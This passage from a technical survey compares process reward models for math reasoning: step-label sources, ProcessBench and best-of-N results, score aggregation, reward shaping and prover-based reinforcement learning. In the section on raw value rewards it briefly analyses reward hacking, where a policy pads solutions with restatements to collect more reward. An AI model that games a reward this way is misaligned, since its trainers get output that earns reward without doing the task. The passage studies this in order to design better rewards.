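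Gadetsky and colleagues ran a similar best-of-8 test on three collections, with three random seeds. Ten reward models all scored between 60.0 and 60.8 percent. A model trained on Math-Shepherd labels and one trained on PRM800K both scored 60.4 percent, although their ProcessBench scores are 31.5 and 56.5, respectively.

The same insensitivity appears in two larger models that Zhang and colleagues compared, a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model, which scores whole solutions, and a process reward model of the same size. Their best-of-8 scores were nearly equal, at 68.9 and 69.3 percent, but on ProcessBench the outcome model scored 38.9 and the process model 78.3. A best-of-8 score is therefore a very poor guide to whether a reward model can find errors.

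Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversed ranking to flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer despite an error. Suppose one solution contains an obvious slip but reaches the right answer, and another contains a subtle error and reaches a wrong one. A model that catches only the obvious slip will choose the second solution and be marked wrong. A model that predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer may choose the first.

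That could explain a small gap, but so could the training data. The rollout and judge labels cover solutions by Qwen models, and a Qwen model also wrote the solutions in the best-of-8 test. The PRM800K solutions came from an OpenAI model, so the model trained on human labels had to score solutions in a less familiar style.

The rollout and judge models were trained on the same solutions, so comparing them shows the effect of the labels alone. No other pair allows this. The judge model scored 6.4 points higher than the rollout model on ProcessBench and 0.6 points lower in best-of-8. The human-trained model scored another ten points higher on ProcessBench, which may be partly because PRM800K focuses on convincing wrong answers, and these are good practice for locating errors.

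### Easy problems and hard ones

ProcessBench scores change greatly with problem difficulty, which the averages don't show. In the table, "located" is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model identified the first wrong step, and "cleared" is the percentage of correct solutions in which it found no error.

| Labels | Measure | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
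| Rollout (own data) | located | 62.3 | 35.2 | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| | cleared | 91.2 | 71.9 | 41.3 | 54.4 |
| Judge | located | 44.0 | 33.5 | 24.7 | 22.3 |
| | cleared | 99.0 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.4 |
| Human | located | 53.1 | 48.0 | 35.7 | 29.8 |
| | cleared | 95.3 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 86.3 |
| Rollout (Math-Shepherd) | located | 46.4 | 18.9 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| | cleared | 95.9 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 95.0 |

On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, the model trained on Zhang and colleagues' rollout labels has the highest F1 of the four, 74.0 against 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On OlympiadBench, it accepts only 41.3 percent of correct solutions, while the model trained on human labels accepts 87.3 percent. The rollout-trained model seems to reject correct solutions because the problems are harder.

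Hard labels could teach a reward model to reject valid steps. A model that perfectly predicted hard labels from eight rollouts would still score a valid step below 0.5 whenever the completer had less than about an 8% chance of reaching the right answer from there. This is rare on grade-school problems but common on olympiad problems, and one low score is enough to fail a whole solution. False alarms also hurt the model's measured ability to locate real errors on ProcessBench, which counts only the first step the model flags.

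The cut-off may make this worse. Like ProcessBench, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) chooses the cut-off that gives the best F1 on GSM8K and uses it for every collection. A cut-off that suits GSM8K's easy problems may be too high for olympiad problems, where even sound prefixes can have low values.

However, the model trained on Math-Shepherd labels fails in the opposite way. It accepts 93.8 percent of correct OlympiadBench solutions but locates only 7.4 percent of the errors. Zhang and colleagues report results for seven models trained on rollout labels, including their own early trials and models from other groups. All seven miss most errors on these hard problems, locating at most 15 percent, but only some also reject many correct solutions. The share of correct solutions they accept ranges from 28 to 94 percent.

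More rollout data may not help much. Scores rose from 28.9 with Math-Shepherd data to 40.1 with Zhang and colleagues' data. They attribute the rise to their larger dataset, but the solutions and completers also changed. Their early trial used more than three times as many solutions as that dataset, yet its models scored only 40.2.

Human labels generalized better to hard problems. The PRM800K labels cover only MATH problems, yet the model trained on them did best of the four on both olympiad collections. The judge-trained model was more lenient and missed more errors. Some of that leniency arose in training, because the judge scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly, while the smaller model trained on its labels scored 46.5.

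### Errors in solutions with right answers

ProcessBench contains 521 flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer despite an invalid step. Validity and success differ most clearly in these cases. A model that has learned to predict success should accept many of them.

Zhang and colleagues used these cases to compare two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The one trained on Math-Shepherd labels found the wrong step in 3.8 percent of them, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2 percent. These percentages weight the four collections equally, although only seven cases come from GSM8K. In total, the Math-Shepherd model found about 19 of the 521 errors, and the PRM800K model found about 174.

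The Math-Shepherd model finds few errors of any kind, which could be enough to explain its low figure. Comparing its results on flawed positives with its results on all flawed solutions helps show whether it is.

| Problems | Human labels: all errors located | Human labels: right answer only | Math-Shepherd labels: all errors located | Math-Shepherd labels: right answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
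| MATH | 48.0% | 50.0% | 18.9% | 9.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 31.7% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 1.2% |

The human-trained model does almost as well when the final answer is right as it does overall. The Math-Shepherd model's rate falls by about half on MATH and OlympiadBench and by more on Omni-MATH. Leniency alone would lower both of its columns equally, so this model's scores also seem to depend on whether the solution reaches the right answer. Its right-answer column is based on only about nine, seven and three errors.

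Rollout labels would produce this pattern because completers can often recover from the same errors, so the labels mark those steps as correct. Three rollout-trained models from other groups found more of the errors in flawed positives (10 to 14 percent), but still far fewer than the model trained on PRM800K.

### Turning step scores into one score

Choosing among whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number, and the best way to combine them depends on what the scores mean.

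If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier steps are valid, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is valid. Lightman and colleagues used the product for this reason. The minimum is a simpler alternative that scores a solution by its worst step. In their experiments, the product chose a right answer 78.2 percent of the time and the minimum 77.6 percent. They note that the product slightly favours shorter solutions, because each extra step multiplies it by a number below one.

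If each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, the last score already takes the whole solution into account. Multiplying it by earlier scores penalises the solution for risks it has since overcome.

In the running example, one solution takes step A, the correct relation, and then completes the long calculation. Another takes step B, the unjustified leap, and then uses the pattern to compute an answer. The scores below are invented.

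| Solution | Value scores | Product | Last | Validity scores | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the calculation | 0.30, 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.95 | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| B, then the answer | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.20, 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

With value scores, multiplying the step scores ranks B higher because A's early score was low, while using the last score correctly ranks A higher. With validity scores, multiplying ranks A higher, but the last scores are equal because B's final line follows from the pattern. Using only the last score leaves out the one step in B that the model scored low.

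Zhang and colleagues report that, in practice, the last score works much better for models trained on rollout labels, while the product or minimum works better for those trained on human or judge labels. Their detailed results support the second claim better than the first. For the model trained on PRM800K, the last score gave the lowest average of the three rules with both policies they tested, though the differences were small with one.

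Results for rollout-trained models are mixed. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, the last score gave the best average for only one of four such models, and with a 72-billion-parameter policy it gave the best average for none. Much of the problem comes from the science and engineering questions from MMLU, where the last score usually did badly. Without those questions, the last score was the best rule for three of the four models with the smaller policy. On OlympiadBench, it was best for all four.

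The rule for combining step scores matters about as much as the choice of labels. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores, their Math-Shepherd model got 64.3 percent in best-of-8 and their PRM800K model got 64.9 percent. The Math-Shepherd model did best with the last score, at 65.4 percent, and the PRM800K model did best with the minimum, at 65.6 percent. The main comparison used the product for every model, which may have put the models trained on rollouts at a disadvantage.

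Gadetsky and colleagues found a small exception to the theory. Their unsupervised model estimates whether each step is valid, but using the last step's score worked marginally better than using the product of all the step scores.

Even when step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, the last step can determine the solution's score. Zhang and colleagues tested four publicly available reward models, including one trained on Math-Shepherd labels, and found that the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. They interpret this as a drift from judging the process to judging the outcome. It is also expected of a model trained on rollouts, because the last step usually states the answer and so determines whether the solution succeeds.

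### Why step labels won clearly in an earlier comparison

Lightman and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about human step labels in 2023. They compared a process reward model trained on PRM800K with an outcome reward model trained on final answers, using each to choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. The process model chose a solution with the right answer 78.2 percent of the time, clearly beating both the outcome model and majority voting. The outcome model was only slightly better than majority voting.

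The process model also did better on 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions per question. It got 72.9 percent right, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome model and 61.3 percent for majority voting.

This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the two studies compared step labels with different alternatives. Lightman and colleagues' outcome model was trained only on whether each whole solution reached the right answer. Rollout labels also come from final answers, but they give a separate estimate for each prefix, so they carry some information about where a solution went wrong. The 2023 result shows that step labels can beat final-answer labels, but not whether they beat rollout labels.

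A smaller experiment by the same group helps to explain the advantage over final-answer labels. The main comparison had trained the two reward models on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical ones, with three kinds of labels:

- step labels from the large process reward model, which stood in for human labellers;
- a single label per solution from the same large model, positive only if it accepted every step;
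- a single label per solution based on the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large model came second, ahead of final-answer labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between these two to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the large model can reject but a final-answer check accepts. Better information about validity therefore improved the choice of solutions, even though the test scored only final answers.

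The number of solutions a reward model chooses from might also matter. Suppose one in 200 solutions is wrong but gets the model's top score. A sample of eight has about a 4 percent chance of including one, while a sample of 1,860 almost certainly includes one. Lightman and colleagues found that the process model's lead over the outcome model grew as the number of solutions increased. On the easiest problems, the outcome model got slightly worse with more solutions.

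When Zhang and colleagues used a larger sample of 64 solutions per problem, human labels had no similar lead over rollout labels. Averaged over six collections, their PRM800K model scored 55.2 percent and their Math-Shepherd model 54.9 percent, both below majority voting at 56.3 percent. A larger gap might still appear with more than 64 solutions.

The source of the solutions is a more promising explanation. In the 2023 study, the same model wrote both the test solutions and the solutions that people labelled, so the reward model learned from the same kinds of mistakes that it later had to detect. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a reward model trained on the same human labels had to judge solutions written by another company's model.

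The policy's ability matters too, especially when comparing a reward model with majority voting. Zhang and colleagues' policy is very good at MATH, where majority voting got 87.1 percent. At least one of its eight solutions was right on 92.0 percent of the problems, so a reward model choosing among them could gain less than five points over majority voting.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels to choose among 64 solutions to each MATH problem from each of three policies. With a weak Mistral model as the policy, the reward model got 33.2 percent right and majority voting got 22.8 percent. With a Llama model, the figures were 65.4 and 63.2 percent. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the strongest of the three, the reward model got 69.6 percent, slightly below majority voting at 70.6 percent. A reward model's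 failure to beat majority voting can therefore be due as much to the policy as to the labels.

### Current ProcessBench standings

The leading reward models on ProcessBench no longer rely on rollout labels alone. The table combines results from several groups, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Average F1 | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 87.9 | not trained as a reward model |
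| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | rollout labels that a judge confirmed |
| GPRM-14B | 75.8 | a teacher model's analyses of steps, plus hard cases from PRM800K |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | rollout labels that a judge confirmed |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | human labels |
| Gadetsky and colleagues' model | about 48 | none |
| Best model of Jia and colleagues | 40.2 | final answers only |
| Zhang and colleagues' rollout model | 40.1 | rollout labels |

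The two strongest Qwen models are Zhang and colleagues' final versions, and they remain competitive in 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM strongest overall in its comparison and linked this to the large amount of step supervision used to train it.

o1-mini, a general reasoning model used as a judge, scores 87.9, higher than any of these reward models. But it was released in 2024, and more recent comparisons, such as *LSR-Ben* (2026), include newer judges like GPT-5.5, so 87.9 isn't necessarily the limit of what a prompted model can do.

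In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions, had a strong teacher model analyse each step, and trained their own model on these analyses. They then continued training it with reinforcement learning on difficult examples from the human-labelled data.

The reward model GPRM receives the rest of the solution when it judges a step. The GPRM paper argues that an exploratory step can look like an error until later steps make use of it. In the paper's analysis, showing the model the later steps reduced the share of cases in which it misplaced the first error from 37.6 to 15.7 percent. This makes the score depend on what the solver wrote next, although the step's validity does not. Later text can help a model recognise a valid step, but it could also make an invalid one look better if the solver still reached the right answer.

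The leading models' advantage comes mostly from harder problems. On GSM8K, GPRM-14B scores 74.7 and Zhang and colleagues' rollout-trained model scores 74.0. On Omni-MATH, the hardest collection, GPRM-14B scores 75.3 and the rollout-trained model scores 19.8.

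## Which policy each kind of reward makes best

When step scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, how they add up over a whole solution matters as much as their accuracy. Two rewards that rank the possible next steps identically can still make different policies best, and two that score a step differently can make the same policy best.

### What summed progress rewards

Take a solution of $H$ steps that runs from the problem alone, $s_1 = x$, to the finished text, $s_{H+1}$. The solution's total progress is

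$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) = \big[V^{\mu}(s_2)-V^{\mu}(s_1)\big] + \big[V^{\mu}(s_3)-V^{\mu}(s_2)\big] + \cdots + \big[V^{\mu}(s_{H+1})-V^{\mu}(s_H)\big].$$

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. (Mathematicians say that such a sum *telescopes*.) Nothing remains to be written after the last step, so the final value is simply the result $R$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total is therefore

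$$R - V^{\mu}(x).$$

The average of $R$ over all the solutions a policy $\pi$ might write is the policy's success rate, $J(\pi)$, so the average total is $J(\pi) - V^{\mu}(x)$. The subtracted term depends on the problem and the completer but not on the policy. Summed progress therefore ranks policies exactly as the outcome reward does, and validity does not affect the ranking.

The result holds for any completer. In the running example, the better calculator gives step A (the correct relation) progress of $+0.15$ and step B (the unjustified leap) $-0.15$. But if the first solver writes the rest of the solution, it succeeds from A only 30 percent of the time, so the steps after A add $-0.60$ in total progress on average. The average total for the whole solution is $0.30 - 0.75 = -0.45$ through A and $0.60 - 0.75 = -0.15$ through B. The total through B is therefore higher by 0.30, the same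 margin as under the outcome reward, even though A has more progress as a single step.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell proved a more general version of this result in 1999. A policy learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end, so researchers often add bonuses along the way, a practice known as *reward shaping*. A badly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. The theorem describes a kind that cannot. Li and Li (2025), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, restate it for written solutions: choose any function $\Phi$ of the prefix, called a *potential*, and replace the reward $r$ with

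$$r'(s_h,a_h) = r(s_h,a_h) + \Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h).$$

The best policy under $r'$ is then the best policy under $r$. For progress, the potential is the value under the completer. The cancellation depends on several conditions:

- The potential must depend only on the prefix and stay the same for every policy. If each policy were its own completer, its average total would be $J(\pi) - J(\pi) = 0$, and no policy would beat any other.
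- Falls must count as well as rises. If a trainer replaced negative progress with zero, a solver could write an error that cut its value from 0.45 to 0.05, correct it, collect 0.40 and start again.
- The potential must be the same after every finished solution, usually zero. Value breaks this condition, since it ends at 1 or 0, but the breach is harmless because it only pays extra for a right answer. Adding $\alpha$ times the summed progress to the outcome reward gives $(1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^{\mu}(x)$, which ranks policies as $R$ does.
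- If the trainer discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the bonus must be $\gamma\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)$, or the terms no longer cancel.

A reward model's value estimates can serve as the potential even when they are wrong, because the theorem allows any function of the prefix. But if the model's score for the finished solution replaces the check against the known answer, the total reward becomes that score minus a constant, and training favours solutions that the model overrates.

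If a model predicts progress directly, instead of subtracting one value from another, its rewards may not telescope. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that such a model can still work if its errors are small. The loss in the trained policy's success rate is bounded by an amount that grows with the length of the solution, the error in the estimates, and how poorly the data cover the steps a policy might take.

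### Why raw values reward delay

Many reward models trained on rollouts score a step by the value after it, without subtracting the value before it. The sum is then $V^{\mu}(s_2) + V^{\mu}(s_3) + \cdots + V^{\mu}(s_{H+1})$, in which no terms cancel. Every extra step adds to the sum unless the value after it is zero, so longer solutions get a higher total reward.

If the first solver writes step B and then the right answer, it earns $0.60 + 1 = 1.60$. If it writes B, restates the result nine times and then gives a wrong answer, it earns $10 \times 0.60 + 0 = 6.00$. The best strategy is to reach a promising prefix and keep restating the result. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that using raw values as rewards can make a worse policy look best.

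When Setlur and colleagues added raw prover values to the outcome reward, their model learned to open its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This failure was slightly different, because their training rule credits a step only with the prover's value immediately after it, so the model had nothing to gain from later steps by waiting. Under this rule, raw value and progress rank the possible next steps identically, because they all start from the same prefix.

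The difference comes from sampling, because training tries only a few of the possible steps. Whenever the model tries a restatement, it earns a positive reward if rewards are raw values, but about zero if they measure progress. Setlur and colleagues explain the advantage of progress this way, saying that it reduces the noise in each update.

### The running example under each reward

This direct comparison of the rewards relies on some simplifying assumptions. The route through A takes four valid steps, but the first solver abandons the calculation 70 percent of the time and gives no answer. The route through B takes two steps, the invalid leap and an answer that follows from it. A third option is to write the restatement, C, ten times and stop. The table gives the average total reward for each option.

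| Reward | A, then the calculation | B, then an answer | C ten times, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Progress, summed | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.45 |
| Value after each step, summed | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| One point per valid step, summed | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Validity scores, multiplied or minimum | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right answer, minus 0.4 per invalid step | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

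Rewarding progress makes B the best choice, as rewarding the outcome does. Each restatement earns zero, and a solver that then stops without answering loses 0.45. Restatement itself carries no penalty, so a solver that writes C once and then B earns the same $+0.15$ as one that starts with B.

Summing the validity scores makes C the best policy, because each restatement is valid and earns another point. Multiplying the scores, or taking the lowest, removes the incentive to add steps and gives B zero because it contains an invalid step. But C's ten restatements still tie with A, because every step in both is valid, even though C never reaches an answer. If a real reward model gives each valid step 0.98, the product is 0.92 for A's four steps and 0.98 for a single restatement, so the best policy is to restate the problem once and stop.

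A validity reward therefore needs to be combined with a reward for reaching an answer. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each invalid step, A earns 0.30 and B earns $0.60 - \lambda$, so A earns more when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.3. The solver then succeeds 30 percent of the time instead of 60, at least until it gets better at the calculation. The better calculator would choose A without any penalty, so the penalty needed depends on the solver and can change during training.

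The threshold also depends on how the calculation fails. Suppose that instead of abandoning it, the solver makes one invalid step in each failed attempt. The penalty then applies to 70 percent of the solutions through A, so their average reward is $0.30 - 0.70\lambda$. This exceeds B's average reward only when $\lambda$ is above 1, where both are below the zero reward for giving no answer. B is therefore the best choice when the penalty is below 0.6, and giving no answer is the best choice above that. A trainer could make A the best choice by rewarding only solutions that have a right answer and no invalid steps, which would give A an average reward of 0.30 and the other two zero.

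### Why progress needs a different prover

If summed progress favours the same policy as the outcome reward, it might seem pointless to use it. Setlur and colleagues use it to speed up learning. Their training rule gives each step the reward

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h),$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's own chance of success after the step, $A^{\mu}$ is the step's progress under the prover, and $\alpha$ sets the prover's weight.

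They show that the prover cannot be the policy itself. Progress under the policy is $Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h) - V^{\pi}(s_h)$, and $V^{\pi}(s_h)$ is the same for every step the policy might write from that prefix. Subtracting the same amount from every option has no average effect on training, because the probabilities of the options must still sum to one. The reward therefore acts like $(1+\alpha)Q^{\pi}$, which pushes the policy in the same direction as the outcome reward, but harder. For the first solver, it widens the gap between B and A from 0.30 to $0.30(1+\alpha)$.

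If the rule credited each step with its own progress plus all later progress, the same argument would remove the influence of every other prover too. That sum telescopes to an average of $Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h) - V^{\mu}(s_h)$, and the subtracted value is the same for every option. The prover influences training only because Setlur and colleagues credit each step with its own progress alone. Their rule treats the prefixes as fixed by the previous version of the policy, so it ignores how a step changes the prover's later scores. As a result, the guarantee that the best policy stays the same no longer fully applies.

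In the running example, if the first solver is the policy and the better calculator is the prover, the reward is $0.30 + 0.15\alpha$ for A and $0.60 - 0.15\alpha$ for B. When $\alpha$ exceeds 1, training pushes the solver towards A, from which it succeeds half as often as from B. (Setlur and colleagues used weights of 3 and 5 in reinforcement learning.) This could help, since a solver that writes A more often gets more practice at the long calculation and may eventually succeed from A more than 60 percent of the time. If it doesn't improve, it ends up worse than the outcome reward would have made it.

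#### Provers that are too strong or too weak

Provers have the same limitation as the completers that produce rollout labels. If a prover is very strong or very weak, its value stays close to 1 or 0 throughout, so every step has progress near zero.

Setlur and colleagues suggest a simple way to adjust a prover's strength. The policy makes $K$ attempts from each prefix, and the prover counts as successful if any attempt reaches the right answer. As with hard labels, the prover's chance of success is $1-(1-V)^K$, where $V$ is the policy's own chance. The table shows the gap between such a prover's chances of success for A and B. Its second row uses a harder problem, on which the policy's chances are a tenth as high.

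| Policy's value after A and B | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.00001 |
| 0.03 and 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

On the easier problem, two attempts separate the steps slightly better than one, and 32 attempts hardly separate them. On the harder problem, 32 attempts work much better than four. No single $K$ suits both problems, and the best $K$ will change as the policy improves. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to choose good provers for a policy that keeps changing.

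They also tested the idea on a toy task, in which a policy writes ten symbols and succeeds if they include a hidden run of five. A single number set the prover's strength, and the policy started out imitating a prover of strength 5. Provers with strengths from about 8 to 15 helped the policy learn. Outside that range, progress was close to zero after most prefixes.

#### How much a prover can help

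Separating the steps isn't enough, because a prover could separate them in the wrong order. Setlur and colleagues express both requirements in a theorem. For one small update, they claim that the policy's success rate rises by at least an amount proportional to

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\pi}(A^{\mu}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[A^{\mu}A^{\pi}\big],$$

averaged over prefixes. The variance is large when the prover gives very different scores to the steps the policy might write. The average product is negative when the prover tends to favour steps that lower the policy's own chances.

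However, the proof in their appendix reverses a sign, and the bound cannot hold in general. Suppose a policy has a 0.1 percent chance of success after either of two equally likely steps, while the prover's chances are 90 and 10 percent. The variance is 0.16 and the average product is zero, so the theorem implies a sizeable gain. But a small update changes the probability of each step by only a small percentage, so it can raise the policy's 0.1 percent chance of success by only a small percentage of 0.1 percent.

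With the sign corrected, the gain from a small update is approximately proportional to

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\pi}(A^{\pi}) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[A^{\pi}A^{\mu}\big],$$

averaged over the prefixes the policy visits. The variance is now that of the policy's own progress, and it measures what the outcome reward would achieve alone. The prover contributes only through the product. It helps at once if it tends to agree with the policy about which steps are better, and it helps more if it also separates them widely. For the first solver with the better calculator as prover, the gain at the choice between A and B is proportional to $0.0225 - 0.0225\alpha$. It disappears at $\alpha = 1$, the weight at which A and B earned equal rewards.

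Much of the practical advice still holds after the correction. A weak prover can still improve a stronger policy. If the policy's chances of success are 0.80 after one step and 0.90 after another, and the prover's are 0.20 and 0.60, both rank the steps in the same order, but the gap is four times as large for the prover. When the policy almost always fails, though, the prover adds almost nothing to the policy's success rate in a single update. It can make useful steps more common, such as the first three symbols of the hidden run, so that the policy begins to succeed many updates later, but the theorem doesn't establish that this will happen.

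### Assumptions that would make the two rewards agree

A trainer wouldn't have to choose between rewarding progress and rewarding validity if valid steps always raised the chance of success and invalid ones always lowered it. Some theoretical work assumes something close to this.

#### Valid steps have higher value

Li and Li consider an ideal policy that, after a correct prefix, is more likely to write a correct step than a wrong one. They assume that this policy is much more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. They then derive an ordering in which value rises with each further correct step in a solution and falls with each further wrong one, with every correct step above the starting value and every wrong step at or below it. If the ordering held, validity and progress would never conflict.

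Step A is a counterexample because it is valid but has negative progress. The proof excludes such steps by treating all correct prefixes of the same length as if they had the same value. It writes the value before a step as a mixture of the values after correct and wrong continuations, then uses the average over correct continuations as the value after the specific correct step in the solution. Averaging removes the difference between correct steps that the solver can finish from and those it can't.

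The assumption that a wrong step lowers the chance of success also fails for an ideal policy. A solver that maximised its success rate without any limits could repair every error, so its chance of success would be as high after a wrong step as after a correct one. The assumption fits a solver that usually finishes sound work but seldom recovers from a mistake.

Li and Li checked their assumption using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal policy. They ran 32 rollouts from each step of 128 correct and 128 incorrect solutions. The estimated value was generally above 0.5 for correct steps and below 0.15 for wrong ones.

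This large gap is weak evidence about validity, because they counted every prefix of an incorrect solution as incorrect, even if all its steps were valid. They also used rollouts from another model to judge whether the next step was correct. The check shows that value is higher along successful solutions than along failed ones, which would be true even if valid and invalid steps were equally useful.

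#### Valid solutions are more often right

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a weaker assumption about whole solutions, that correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. They study training in which a program checks only the final answer, and claim that for this reason the reward still favours correct reasoning.

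The training method they analyse, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group average. Let $q$ be the share of solutions with correct reasoning, $c_1$ their chance of a right answer, and $c_0$ the chance for the rest. In a large group the average reward is $qc_1 + (1-q)c_0$. Subtracting it gives

$$(1-q)(c_1-c_0) \quad\text{and}\quad -q(c_1-c_0)$$

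for solutions with correct and incorrect reasoning respectively. GRPO then divides both by the group's standard deviation, which leaves their signs alone. If $c_1 > c_0$, correct reasoning earns more than the average and incorrect reasoning earns less. Wen and colleagues conclude that $q$ rises steadily in training.

Their assumption is reasonable for whole solutions, because they count reasoning as correct only if it is accurate and complete, and such reasoning should nearly always end in the right answer. The conclusion may still not hold, because different solutions share their opening steps.

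In the running example, the first solver begins with A half the time and finishes 30 percent of those attempts, so 15 percent of its solutions are fully correct, and $c_1 = 1$. The other 85 percent include all the solutions through B. About 35 percent of that 85 percent reach the right answer, so the assumption holds comfortably. But the solver is twice as likely to succeed from B as from A, so the reward also pushes it to begin with B. If the solver can't improve at the long calculation and comes to choose A only a fifth of the time, its accuracy rises from 45 to 54 percent while the share of fully correct solutions falls from 15 to 6 percent.

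A right answer gets the same reward through B as through A, but failed attempts at the calculation lower the average reward for starting with A. The theorem's conclusion would follow if training could adjust the probability of each whole solution separately. It could also hold in this example if the solver learned the calculation quickly enough.

Wen and colleagues expect $c_0$ to fall as training removes lucky guesses, but in this example it rises from 0.35 to 0.51. They acknowledge that before this training, models often reach right answers through inaccurate or incomplete reasoning. In their experiments, where a language model judged the reasoning, training made correct reasoning more common, so the example shows a possible outcome rather than the usual one.

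#### Step rewards that sum to the outcome

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie ask how much more data a learner needs if it is given only the total reward for each solution instead of a reward for each step. Their method fits a model of the step rewards whose sum matches the observed totals, then trains a policy on the fitted rewards. They prove that the extra data needed grows only as a power of the number of steps, provided that the original data cover the steps other policies would take.

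This does not show that final answers can replace validity labels. Their framework defines the total as the sum of the true step rewards. Progress rewards add up to the result of the final-answer check, up to a constant, but validity scores don't. With one point per valid step, the four steps through A sum to 4, whereas a check of the final answer gives 1 or 0. A learner trained only on those checks could not recover the validity scores, however many solutions it was given. It could learn that solutions through B often succeed, but not that B contains an unjustified leap.

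The favourable data requirement also helps less with written solutions than it first appears. It helps most when many histories lead to the same state, as when a robot can reach one position by several routes, because a single visit to that position provides information about all of them. In a written solution, the state is the prefix, which contains everything written so far, so two different histories never lead to the same state. In discussing training on preferences, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that covering every state in this setting essentially means covering every whole solution. The data needed for this can grow exponentially with the solution's length.

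## What search and reinforcement learning with each reward produced

A solver can use step scores without further training. In *beam search*, the solver writes several candidate steps, keeps the partial solutions that a scoring model scores highest, and continues from those. With a budget of 20 samples and room for five partial solutions, the solver writes 20 first steps, keeps five, and writes four continuations of each, again 20 in total. Because the solutions are unfinished when they are scored, the search may keep different ones depending on whether the model scores validity or value.

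### Choosing among partial solutions

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, argued that search needs to score unfinished solutions by value, meaning their chance of reaching the right answer, because a correctness score covers only the steps already written.

They trained their scoring model by labelling every step with whether its solution reached the right answer. They show that the model with the smallest squared error on these labels gives each prefix $s$ the score

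$$f(s) = \frac{\text{training solutions through } s \text{ that end correctly}}{\text{all training solutions through } s},$$

which is an estimate of value. Most prefixes of a long solution occur only once in the training data, where this fraction is simply 0 or 1. Useful estimates must therefore come from the model's ability to generalise across similar prefixes.

Their best evidence comes from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. From 1, 1, 4 and 6, the step $1 + 1 = 2$ is correct, but it leaves 2, 4 and 6, from which even a perfect solver cannot make 24. The step uses up both 1s, whereas a line of algebra leaves the earlier facts available.

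Yu and colleagues compared two rules for labelling steps. The first counted a step as positive if it was logically correct, and the second only if it also contributed to a right answer. The labels agreed on 98.6 percent of steps in GSM8K, the grade-school collection, but on only 56.9 percent in the Game of 24. They can differ only when a step is correct but unhelpful, so about 43 percent of the Game of 24 steps were of this kind, compared with 1.4 percent in GSM8K.

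In the Game of 24, about 10 percent of the solver's unguided solutions were right. Search with the value model raised this to about 80 percent, and search with the model trained on correct-and-helpful labels did about as well. The model trained on correctness alone did not guide the search towards right answers. On GSM8K, with 20 samples, the share of right answers was 65.8 percent with the value model, 65.9 percent with the correctness model and 67.4 percent with the correct-and-helpful model.

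The correctness model was much more useful once the solutions were finished. The table gives the accuracy of the final chosen answer, with Llama2-7B as the solver.

| Method | Game of 24, 20 samples | Game of 24, 100 samples | GSM8K, 20 samples | GSM8K, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 10.3% | 11.7% | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Correctness model ranks finished solutions | 60.3% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 70.8% |
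| Outcome-trained model ranks finished solutions | 65.3% | 95.3% | 65.5% | 71.9% |
| Value model guides the search | 78.7% | 98.3% | 69.0% | 73.8% |

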